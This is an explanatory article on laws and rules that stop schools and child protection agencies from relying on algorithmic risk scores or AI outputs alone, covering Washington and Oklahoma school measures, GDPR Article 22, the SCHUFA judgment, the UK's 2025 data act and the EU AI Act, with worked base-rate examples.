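# Limits on using algorithmic outputs as sole evidence in decisions about children

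## Why a score about a child needs other evidence beside it

Child protection agencies, schools and police forces use computer systems that produce information about individual children. An *algorithmic output* is any of this information that a decision-maker may use, such as a score, prediction, alert, classification or written summary. The best-known type in child protection is the *risk score*, a number that ranks a child or family by the estimated chance of a specified future event, such as a further report of abuse. A *sole-basis rule* is a law, professional rule or agency policy that forbids basing a decision on a specified kind of evidence alone. If such a rule covers risk scores, a social worker may read the score and act on the case, provided that other evidence supports the action.

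### Four strengths of rule

The mildest limit forbids relying on the output alone. Washington State's facial recognition law, which the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5956* (2026) reprints and proposes to amend, lets police count a match towards probable cause in a criminal investigation, but not as the "sole basis" for it. The California Legislature's *SB 1248* would put the same limit on state agencies when they decide against someone over a benefit or a professional licence. European data protection law has a similar limit for decisions made solely by computer.

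The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) limits the weight schools can give AI tools, forbidding their use as the "primary basis" for grading, discipline, placement, promotion and other high-stakes decisions. A Washington bill, which dealt mainly with school discipline, would instead have limited an automated system's effect on the outcome. The system could not be the "sole or determinative basis" for suspending or expelling a pupil. A *determinative basis* is evidence without which the decision would have been different, even if the decision-maker also considered other evidence. The bill passed the state Senate in February 2026, but *SB 5956* (2026), on the bill tracker Legilist, shows it back in the Senate Rules Committee on 12 March, so it did not become law in that session.

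Staff at the Indiana Department of Child Services may use an approved AI tool to draft an email or summarise meeting notes, but they must not use AI "to replace or support" decisions about a child's safety, placement or permanent home (*Use of AI Assisted Work*, 2026).

A hypothetical case shows how the four rules differ. A monitoring system flags a pupil's message as a threat, a classmate has made a vague complaint about the same pupil, and the school suspends the pupil. A ban on sole reliance would not prohibit the suspension, because the school had a second item of evidence, however weak. A ban on primary reliance would prohibit it if the school relied mostly on the alert. A determinative-basis rule requires someone to ask what the school would have done with the complaint alone. If it would only have spoken to the pupil, the suspension breaks the rule. Indiana's wording, if applied to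 schools, would have barred the school from considering the alert at all.

"Primary" and "determinative" cover different cases. A score that is a small part of the evidence can still tip an evenly balanced decision, which makes it determinative but not primary. A score can also be the main evidence in a file where the rest would have been enough to support the decision, which makes it primary but not determinative. Under a strict reading of the determinative test, a score may never change a decision, so its only use is to prompt enquiries whose findings then justify the decision by themselves. That is arguably the right use for it, but few buyers of these systems would say they bought them for that purpose.

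### The decisions and how sure anyone must be

How much other evidence a decision needs depends on the *standard of proof*, which is how sure the decision-maker must be before acting. In child protection, this standard rises as the case goes on.

A case begins with a report. Under existing California law, as summarised in the California Legislature's *AB 601* (2025), health practitioners, social workers and certain other professionals must report abuse or neglect that they know of or reasonably suspect, without having to prove it. The agency then makes a *screening decision* to investigate the report (screen it in) or not (screen it out), usually based on whether the allegation, if true, would meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. American agencies screened out 42.4 per cent of referrals in 2017, according to Munro's *Predictive analytics in child protection* (2019). In England,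 the Children Act 1989 requires a local authority to investigate once it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm.

After an investigation, most American states ask whether abuse is more likely than not, though some accept a lower standard. Social workers' judgements about future harm usually rest on the same balance of probability, according to *Predicting the future in child and family social work*. Courts are stricter about the facts behind such a judgement. An English court considering a care order may conclude that a child is likely to suffer harm only from facts proved on the balance of probabilities, as the House of Lords held in *Re H* in 1996. "Likely" there means a real possibility that the court cannot sensibly ignore, which may be well under even odds, but suspicion is not enough to establish the underlying facts. In an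 emergency, a court can authorise removal on reasonable cause to believe that the child is in danger, leaving proof for the full hearing. An American court needs at least "clear and convincing" evidence to end a parent's rights permanently, as the US Supreme Court held in *Santosky v. Kramer* in 1982.

The proof a school needs depends on the decision it is making. Offering a pupil support requires none, and Washington's bill expressly left schools free to analyse behaviour records by computer to set a "level of concern" for that purpose. Grading requires academic judgement against set criteria. Discipline involves disputed facts. Since *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), an American public school that suspends a pupil for up to ten days must tell the pupil the accusation, explain the evidence if the pupil denies it, and hear the pupil's side. English head teachers must establish the facts on the balance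 of probabilities before excluding a pupil, while the standard of proof for expulsion varies between American states.

A score that gives ample reason to telephone a family may be far from enough to justify removing a child. A rule that sets the same limits on using the score for every decision will be too strict early in a case or too lax later.

### What a score measures

A risk score shows roughly how often the predicted event followed in past cases with similar records. It does not show whether this child's stepfather hit her last week. Two families with identical records receive identical scores, even if the violent partner has moved out of only one of the homes. *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (Keddell, 2019) treats this as a question of rights, because a family placed in a high-risk group is judged on its resemblance to other people rather than on its own present conduct.

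Databases omit much of what distinguishes such families. For a 2022 study, Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed screening workers at an American child welfare agency. They found that the workers' reliance on the tool depended partly on information they had about a case that the model lacked (abstracted in the National Children's Advocacy Center's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare*, 2026). Munro adds that predictive tools leave out the good in a family. For example, a grandmother who takes the children every weekend may matter more to their safety than anything in the file, but there is seldom a field to record this.

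The records contain a history of contact with agencies. Munro cites an estimate that only about one in ten cases of maltreatment in England comes to official notice, and the gaps are not random, since poor families and ethnic minorities are overrepresented in the files. Keddell says the data represent reported abuse rather than abuse itself. A family that can pay for private help may have no record, whatever happens at home, while one that housing officers, police and benefit staff have observed for years has a long one.

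No database lists every harmed child, so developers train their models on a *proxy outcome*, a recorded event that stands in for harm. Common choices are a further report, an official finding of abuse, or placement in care. Each of these depends on a decision by someone in or around an agency. If one district office removes children more readily than another, a model trained on removals will give that district's families higher scores. The model will look accurate when its developers check it, because removals do follow more often in that district.

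A score can also rest on errors and crude categories. Munro quotes the researcher Philip Gillingham on risk forms that ask whether a parent uses illegal drugs, yes or no. A parent who occasionally smokes marijuana after the children are asleep gets the same tick as one who injects heroin several times a day. Professionals also disagree about what counts as maltreatment, so an entry depends partly on who made it. Experience doesn't reliably correct the model either, because when a high score leads to a child's removal, nobody learns whether the harm would have happened.

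These faults can make a tool fail in use. Keddell describes a tool by the American organisation Eckerd Connect and the company Mindshare Technology that rated children's risk of death or serious injury within two years. It gave 4,000 children a 90 per cent or higher chance of such harm but missed children who did come to serious harm, and the authorities soon dropped it. This is an extreme case, and research models do better. But a 2025 review by Bull and colleagues, also abstracted in the National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography, rated the risk of bias as high or unclear in all eleven studies it found of machine learning for prediction in child protection.

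### The arithmetic of a flag

Even a tool with clean data and a well-chosen outcome can be wrong about most of the cases it flags when serious harm is uncommon. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports in a year, and 500 of them concern a child who is suffering serious harm. The *base rate*, how common the harm is in the whole group before anything is known about the individual, is 5 per cent. If a tool flags 60 per cent of those 500 reports and 10 per cent of the other 9,500, it flags 300 correctly and 950 incorrectly. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases in which the harm is real, is 300 divided by 1,250, or 24 per cent.

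The flag is useful because almost one in four flagged families is seriously harming a child, compared with one in twenty across all cases. But about three in four flagged families are not, and 200 children who are being harmed are among the 8,750 cases without a flag.

Suppose a social worker visits each flagged home and watches for a particular sign, such as a child who falls silent and backs away whenever one parent comes in. If workers see this sign in 60 per cent of the homes where harm is real and in 10 per cent of the others, it is six times as likely where harm is real.

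| Group of cases | Harm real | Harm not real | Total | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Flagged by the tool | 300 | 950 | 1,250 | 24% |
| Flagged, and the visitor sees the sign | 180 | 95 | 275 | 65% |
| Flagged, and the visitor does not see it | 120 | 855 | 975 | 12% |
| Flagged, and a letter repeats the records | 300 | 950 | 1,250 | 24% |

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result more quickly in odds. It multiplies the odds of harm before the new evidence by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is when harm is real than when it is not. The starting odds are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. The flag has a likelihood ratio of six (60 per cent against 10), which makes the odds 6 to 19, a probability of 24 per cent. The sign also has a ratio of six, which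 makes the odds 36 to 19, a probability of about 65 per cent. That exceeds "more likely than not" but is well short of what most lawyers would understand by "clear and convincing".

In this example the computer and the visitor provide equally strong evidence. A visitor who saw the sign in a home picked at random from the 10,000 would also be right only 24 per cent of the time. A second piece of evidence is needed because the event is rare and each piece of evidence is imperfect, whether or not computers are worse judges than people.

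The source of the second piece of evidence matters a great deal. Suppose that instead of visiting, the worker receives a letter from another agency describing the family as "well known to services", based on the same records that produced the flag. The agency would write such a letter about nearly every flagged family, whether or not a child was being harmed. The letter's likelihood ratio among flagged cases is therefore close to one, and the chance of harm stays at about 24 per cent. But the letter looks like corroboration, and a worker who treated it as another factor of six would believe the chance was 65 per cent. The file would also satisfy a ban on relying on the score alone, since it now holds two documents.

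*Independent evidence* is evidence that does not come from the same data or source as the output and was not shaped by it. The second condition is easy to overlook. A visitor who has seen the flag and expects trouble may mistake ordinary shyness for fear. If the visitor now reports the sign in 80 per cent of homes with real harm and in 40 per cent of the others, the ratio between these rates drops from six to two, and the chance of harm after a positive visit falls from 65 per cent to about 39. Nobody has copied anything, but seeing the flag has made the visitor's report much weaker evidence.

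How often a positive result is right can depend as much on the base rate, meaning how common abuse is among the families tested, as on the tool. Munro considers an instrument that detects 90 per cent of abusive families and correctly clears 80 per cent of the rest. If one family in ten is abusive, a third of its positive results are right, but if four in ten are abusive, three-quarters are right. An accuracy figure from families already under investigation is therefore a poor guide to how the same instrument would perform on all the families in a town. People tend to overlook the base rate without help. In a 1978 survey at Harvard Medical School, which Munro also discusses, staff and students were asked how likely it was that a person with a positive test had the disease, and the most common answer was 95 per cent, which does not account for how rare the disease was.

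### The case for the statistics

Decades of research have found that human judgement also does badly on many of the same tests. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs up a case, with statistical (or actuarial) prediction, in which a fixed formula combines the facts. According to *Better Decisions for Children with "Big Data"* (Coulthard, Mallett and Taylor, 2020), he found that the formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one of sixteen studies of human service professionals. Later reviews mostly found the same. The psychologist Robyn Dawes suggested several reasons, including that people tire, give too much weight to recent cases and to the order in which they receive facts, and learn from a small, unrepresentative sample of people. Dawes came to regard using statistics, where they exist, as an ethical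 duty.

Newer studies reach the same conclusion, but with smaller margins than the slogans suggest. Viljoen and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgments. They found that the tools' total scores predicted better, but the studies concerned violent and other offending, not child abuse. For child maltreatment, Van der Put and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting child maltreatment*, found that actuarial instruments outperformed clinical ones. The average accuracy of all the instruments in their analysis was 0.681 on a measure called the area under the curve. This means that, given a random case in which maltreatment followed and a random case in which it did not, an instrument would rate the first as higher risk about 68 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

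Social workers' own forecasts are a low standard to measure an algorithm against. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (Wilkins and Benett, 2025) compared how well 581 social workers and ChatGPT 3.5, an already outdated general chatbot, predicted what would happen next in twelve real, anonymised referrals from an English local authority. It used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and constant fifty-fifty guessing scores 0.50. The social workers averaged 0.49 and the chatbot 0.42, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). Individual workers ranged from 0.22, far better than guessing, to 1.55, far worse. Many of the questions, however, were about whether the authority would hold a meeting or take the child into care. These are again proxy outcomes, and a forecaster could predict them well without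 knowing whether the child is safe.

Professionals also disagree. Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025), in *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, gave 49 Norwegian child welfare workers the same ten invented cases and had them rate the quality of care from 1 to 9. Agreement between raters was about 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and roughly a quarter of the variation came from some workers being consistently stricter than others. Breaking the judgement into separate areas of concern did not improve agreement significantly. The outcome for a family may therefore depend on which worker assesses the case.

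Defenders of professional judgement can fairly reply that workers in these studies had only a page of text, whereas real ones meet the family. The little evidence on whether this improves their predictions is not encouraging. Wilkins's *A case study of long term work with five families* examined forecasts by two social workers and found one 12 per cent more accurate than chance and the other 6 per cent less accurate. Two people are too few to settle the question, but the result is a reason to be wary of assuming that knowing a family better always means predicting its future better.

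A *professional judgement* here means a conclusion that a trained and accountable person reaches from observation, conversation, records and knowledge of the case. Much of it concerns what has already happened and what would help, whereas Meehl's finding is about prediction. That finding gives good reason to let a formula rank reports by risk, but no reason to let one determine that a particular bruise came from a belt. It also undercuts any rule that treats a social worker's signature as sufficient corroboration, because the worker's hunch is uncertain too and can produce false positives.

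### Too much trust and too little

A worker's judgment is a useful check on a score only if the worker is willing to disagree with it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough, and to discount evidence that contradicts it. Munro cites a review that found it to be a significant source of error in aviation and medicine, and argues that child protection may be prone to it too. Designers generally tell staff to treat a score as one factor among several, as the makers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania do, but workers have an incentive to follow it. After a child's death, a worker who followed the score can point to it, while one who made an *override*, a decision that departs from what the output recommends, has to defend that decision alone. Munro thinks staff are more likely to follow the score the more punitive their agency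 is.

The opposite error is to dismiss good advice from an algorithm. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, after experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) in which people lost confidence in a formula more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Coulthard and colleagues cite an early review by the psychologist Jack Sawyer in which statistical methods did best when professionals left the score alone. When professionals adjusted it, the result fell from 75 to 50 per cent on Sawyer's measure. Coulthard and colleagues conclude that a tool's score is evidence, and that anyone who modifies it should have to do so openly, so that others can challenge the change.

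A rule against using a score as the sole basis for a decision works against automation bias but does almost nothing about algorithm aversion. Several of the wordings above apply only when an authority acts against someone, by suspending a pupil, refusing a benefit or establishing grounds for an arrest. A worker who dismisses a correct flag and closes the file breaks none of those rules, and in the example above this could happen to any of 300 children.

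## European and British law on decisions made solely by computer

The best-known sole-basis rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data across the European Union since 2018. The article protects people from decisions made solely by computer that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Britain kept it after leaving the EU, then replaced it in February 2026 with a more permissive version. Both versions depend on whether a person took part in the decision, but neither sets out what evidence that person needed besides the computer's output.

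### The parts of Article 22

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) named three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. National courts must follow the CJEU's rulings on EU law.

The GDPR does not define a decision, and the CJEU reads the word broadly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), until recently Britain's data protection regulator, takes a similar view in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO counts as a decision any conclusion reached by analysis that may influence how someone acts towards a person, but not the mechanical application of a simple rule set by a human. On that view, a software rating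 of a pupil's chances of dropping out would count as a decision, but automatically marking pupils late after 8:50 would not, because it only applies the school's rule.

*Profiling* is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, reliability or behaviour. A risk score about a family fits the definition. Article 22 does not forbid profiling as such, however. A profile that feeds into a wider process with a human element falls outside it, according to the ICO's *What if we want to profile children or make automated decisions about them?*

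A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or status, as a care order or the refusal of a benefit does. Decisions with similarly significant effects include refusing an online loan application and, in the ICO's draft, awarding a grade. The ICO adds that a decision with little effect on most people may be significant for a child.

Article 22 has three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

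Only the second exception, for automated decisions authorised by law, is much use to a child protection agency, because families have no contract with the agency and a parent who fears losing a child can hardly consent freely. A further limit covers sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, which is common in child protection files. Without explicit consent, an automated decision may use such data only where a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

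The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. This matters for children, who are unlikely to write to a data controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data).

### What recital 71 adds for children

Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention children, but recital 71 does. The recital is one of the 173 numbered paragraphs that introduce the regulation and explain the reasons for it. After describing automated decisions and the safeguards they need, it adds, "Such measure should not concern a child."

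The CJEU held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU law, which contains its recitals, has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Courts do use recitals to interpret unclear provisions. The ICO therefore reads the sentence about children as a clear sign that such decisions should not be the norm, but not as an absolute ban. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of EU regulators until 2018, advised organisations to avoid relying on the three exceptions in decisions about children where possible. It accepted that an automated decision about a child might sometimes be necessary, for example to protect the child's welfare, but a child protection agency would presumably say that all its decisions serve that purpose.

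The sentence on children in recital 71 may carry more weight in court than this suggests. The recital also mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision, which Article 22 does not. In 2025 the CJEU held that people have this right, relying partly on the recital. But the court could base that right on Article 15, which entitles people to information about automated decisions. No such article supports the argument that recital 71 bars automated decisions about children. The CJEU's two leading cases concerned adults, so neither tested that argument.

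### When a signature is not enough

Regulators ask for *meaningful human involvement* before they treat a decision as outside Article 22. This means review by a person with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different decision. Without this requirement, an organisation could avoid the rule by having a clerk sign each printout. Under long-standing EU and British guidance, reviewers must not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation, as the Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) records.

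A routine signature does not count as human involvement because it has no effect on the result. If a manager approves every alert without looking into any of them, each pupil gets the same result they would have had without the manager.

Under the ICO's 2026 draft, the reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. This applies to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. It is also not enough to design the system, enter the data, or review a decision only if the person complains. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

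The draft list does not mention time, although a worker with two minutes per case may have every other qualification and still be unable to disagree sensibly. It also sets no minimum rate of disagreement. If a reviewer has never overridden a system in 5,000 cases, the reviewer may be approving its outputs without checking them, or the system may be very good. Finding out would require examining a sample of the cases. Organisations do not currently apply the test consistently, according to the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026).

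### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. It uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decision itself, because its customers chose whether to lend.

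OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden after the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint. The court asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself a decision made solely by computer. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and SCHUFA had produced the score by profiling, with no human judgement. The score also had a significant effect on OQ, the loan applicant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

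The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank could not do so because it did not know that logic. Two organisations could then escape the rule by dividing the work between them. Treating the score as the decision closes the gap and makes producing such a score unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

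The judgment brings Article 22 closer to a rule against determinative evidence. The CJEU looked at how far the score settled the outcome of OQ's application. A bank employee may have read the application before refusing it, but the court did not examine what that employee did. But it set no threshold, and a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog points out that the ruling relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how strongly banks depend on the score.

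### Applying it to a child protection score

Suppose a company in an EU country calculates a risk score for each family reported to a local authority and sends it to a social worker, who decides whether to investigate. No CJEU judgment covers this situation, but the court's reasoning in SCHUFA can be applied to it step by step.

The first step is fairly secure because the company uses personal data to predict what may happen in a family, which is profiling, and no person makes the calculation.

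It is much less certain that the social worker draws strongly on the score. If workers investigate 95 of every 100 families with high scores, that looks like the "almost all cases" of the SCHUFA judgment. But the score changed only about five of those decisions if workers would have investigated 90 of the families without seeing it, and about 50 if they would have investigated 45. The agreement rate is the same either way, so a court would need to know what workers do without the score. A bank considering a stranger's application may have little information besides a score, whereas a social worker has the caller's account and can telephone the school.

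Whether a score has a legal or significant effect on the family is also open to argument. Removing a child plainly has a legal effect, but a score seldom leads directly to removal. An investigation lets officials question the child and leaves a record that may raise the family's next score, so a court could well find it significant. A phone call offering help probably isn't significant. If someone is hurting the child, a low score that leads a worker to close the file could have the most serious outcome, but the child may never learn that there was a decision to contest.

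The analogy is weakest if the authority runs the model itself. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved and that the law would leave a gap between them if the score counted only as preparation for the decision. That gap doesn't exist when the same authority calculates and uses the score, because it can explain it. A court might then treat the score as preparation and ask only whether the social worker's involvement was meaningful.

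If Article 22 covers the score, the authority needs a law that authorises it. Without such a law, the score itself would be an unlawful decision, even if a social worker then reviewed the case carefully.

### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU considered explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that her credit was poor. When she asked for an explanation, she received information that included a score showing very good credit.

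The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A formula or a detailed account of every computational step is not enough, because most people could not use either to contest the result. The judges suggested telling the person how much a change in their data would have changed the outcome. A parent might learn, for example, that the family's score would have been 11 instead of 17 without two old reports that investigators had found baseless. The parent could then challenge those reports.

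A company cannot refuse to disclose information simply by citing trade secrets or other people's privacy. It must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person concerned may see. In child protection, the material might reveal which neighbour called the authority, so a court could have good reason to withhold part of it.

This right to information about the system's logic applies to automated decisions under Article 22. If a social worker is meaningfully involved and the score itself is not a decision, the family may have no right to an explanation of the score, even though it influenced the worker. They would still have the ordinary right to ask for their personal data, subject to exemptions.

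### Britain since February 2026

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The wording puts the regulators' existing test into statute. Ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

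The larger change is to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, which the old article prohibited, with exceptions. The new articles generally allow them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards mostly apply after the computer has decided. A British school could in principle let software assign pupils to ability groups from their test marks, if it offered the safeguards and met the rest of data protection law. An EU school would need explicit consent, a contract that made this necessary or a law that authorised it.

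For child protection, the difference is smaller than it first appears. Article 22B still prohibits significant automated decisions based even partly on sensitive data, unless there is explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. This covers such decisions when the model uses a parent's psychiatric history or a child's disability. An organisation such as a charity also cannot make significant decisions about a child solely by computer if it relies on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a list of approved purposes that includes safeguarding children.

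The police have separate rules, which took effect on the same date and apply only to decisions with adverse effects. Police may withhold the safeguards when, for example, applying them would prejudice an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision would not count if a clerk could have objected but never did.

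The ICO's detailed guidance on the new articles is still a consultation draft from 31 March 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's role and powers on 30 September, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. On 13 November, the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is due later. The draft shows how the regulator reads the Act, but courts have not settled whether that reading is right.

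### The EU AI Act and schools

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems by how much harm their use could do, and it places its heaviest duties short of a ban on those it classes as high-risk. In education, the high-risk systems are those intended to:

- decide who gets into a school, college or training course, or assign people to one
- evaluate what students have learned, including when the result steers their further learning
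- assess what level of education a person should receive or can have access to
- monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests

An essay-marking system falls within the second category and exam surveillance within the fourth. A system that does only a narrow or preparatory task may fall outside the high-risk class unless it profiles people. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification in 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

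The Act does not list child protection as a high-risk category. It lists systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, but an investigation is not obviously a service for which a family is eligible. It also lists systems that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a crime victim. The same prediction about the same child could therefore be high-risk when police use it but not when social workers do.

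Under Article 14, the makers of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Unlike Article 22, these duties apply even when a person makes the final decision.

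None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify digital law. The part that amends the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including the educational ones, from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Until then, schools can buy and use these systems without the duties applying, but the GDPR still applies in full.

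The part of the package that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation. The Commission proposed turning Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a statement of when automated decisions are allowed, and making the contract exception available even where a human could have taken the decision. The second change would matter more to lenders than to child protection agencies, which do not rely on contracts. A February 2026 draft by the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi).

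The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's account, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, lists no change to Article 22. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, and negotiations between the two cannot begin until it does. Article 22 therefore still has its original wording in December 2026.

### What the reviewer must have looked at

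In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful human involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the system's data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this as a human decision, although the example does not mention the manager speaking to the employee or checking whether the clock was right.

A social worker could satisfy the same test with a risk score. In the earlier example, 24 per cent of the 1,250 flagged reports involved real harm. Suppose a trained worker with full authority to disagree studies each flag and the records behind it, and agrees with every flag. If those records contain nothing that the model missed, the chance of harm is still 24 per cent, even though a person has considered every case. A computer that combined the score with a paediatrician's findings and a teacher's separate account might have much stronger evidence,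 but its decision could still breach Article 22 because no person took part.

The guidance comes closest to a rule about evidence where it describes what a reviewer should consider. The EU regulators' guidance refers to all the relevant data, which could include facts from outside the system. The ICO's draft refers to the data and factors on which the decision was based, which may be only the system's own inputs. Even the AI Act's strictest oversight rule, which covers some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, requires two people to confirm the result but does not specify any other kind of evidence. American school laws that limit how much weight an output may carry at least raise the question of what other evidence is in the file.

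In Britain, the requirement to look beyond an algorithm's output comes mainly from law other than the rules on automated decisions. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, about a council's plans for its grammar schools, the House of Lords held that a public decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the question correctly. This applies to a social worker considering an algorithmic score as much as to one considering an anonymous letter. But courts give authorities wide discretion over how much to enquire, and generally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information.

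## School discipline and grading laws in Washington State and Oklahoma

A 2026 Oklahoma law limits how much weight schools may give to software when disciplining or grading pupils. A Washington State bill from the same year covered only discipline. It passed the state Senate but failed in the House. The bill went further than Oklahoma's law in trying to stop a software score from being the deciding factor.

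### What Washington's bill covered

Substitute Senate Bill 5956 applied to any *automated decision system*, which the Washington State Legislature defined as a computational process that "makes or materially influences decisions or recommendations concerning a student". The definition covers ordinary statistics as well as AI, so even a spreadsheet that counts a pupil's detentions and turns the row red at five would qualify if staff acted on the colour.

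The bill had two main rules on discipline. The first banned using such a system as the "sole or determinative basis" for suspension, expulsion, emergency removal, a disciplinary transfer to another setting, or exclusion from class, activities or transport. The second barred schools from suspending, expelling, removing or transferring a pupil, or referring one to the police, based solely on a score, prediction or classification. It also barred them from taking these steps based solely on data from surveillance technology "without independent human investigation and consideration of context".

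The second rule's ban on relying solely on a score seems to add nothing for suspensions, because a score that is the only basis for a suspension is also the determinative one. The ban matters for police referrals, which the bill's list of discipline-related decisions omits, so only this weaker rule applied to them. A score that was the deciding factor but not the only one could therefore justify calling the police but not suspending the pupil. A separate section narrowed this gap by letting schools give the police pupils' personal information from these systems only when the law required it or when serious physical harm was imminent at school or a school event.

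### The human investigation clause

The wording about human investigation applies only to surveillance data, not to scores. This is sensible because a recording of one pupil punching another is direct evidence of what happened, and a school that has checked it and heard from both pupils may reasonably need nothing more. A prediction is not evidence that a pupil did something, however carefully the school checks it.

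If a school has a score and a little other evidence, such as a rumour, its decision does not rest solely on the score. The bill did not require anyone to investigate either. The school would only have to satisfy itself that the score did not determine the decision, which it could do without speaking to anyone.

Many monitoring products also produce both surveillance data and classifications. If software scans pupils' messages and labels one a threat, the message is surveillance data and the label is a classification. A school that investigated could rely on the message alone but not on the label alone, and staff who saw the label first might find it hard to interpret the message without being influenced by it.

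The House Education Committee tried to define the investigation in an amendment to the Washington State Legislature's *SSB 5956* (2026). The amendment would have required an authorised employee or contractor to review the surveillance data, assess its accuracy and reliability, and document the investigation and the basis for the decision. The attached staff summary also lists considering the context and exercising independent judgement without having to defer to the output. The main clause already mentioned context, but the operative text does not mention independent judgement. Neither version mentions talking to the pupil, although due process already requires a school to hear the pupil's side.

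### Risk scores and levels of concern

The opening section of the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5956* (2025) declared an intention to prohibit the most harmful uses of automated systems, including predictive risk scores for individual pupils. The bill's first version barred districts from using an automated system to score a pupil's likelihood of misconduct, gang affiliation, crime or violence. It also barred watchlists based "in whole or in part" on such a system.

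The substitute barred districts only from using a system as the "sole or determinative basis to generate" a risk score, and from keeping watchlists "wholly based" on one. The statement of intent stayed the same, which may be why OPB's *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (2026) still reported in March that the bill prohibited predictive risk scoring.

The new clause is hard to apply because it can be read in two ways. The first is that the system is always determinative, since there would be no score without it. This would leave the ban as complete as before, but courts usually assume that legislators who change a bill's words mean to change its effect. The second is that a score is lawful if a person contributes to it, for example if a counsellor rates the pupil's mood before the software calculates the total. A vendor could add a box for that rating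 to almost any product.

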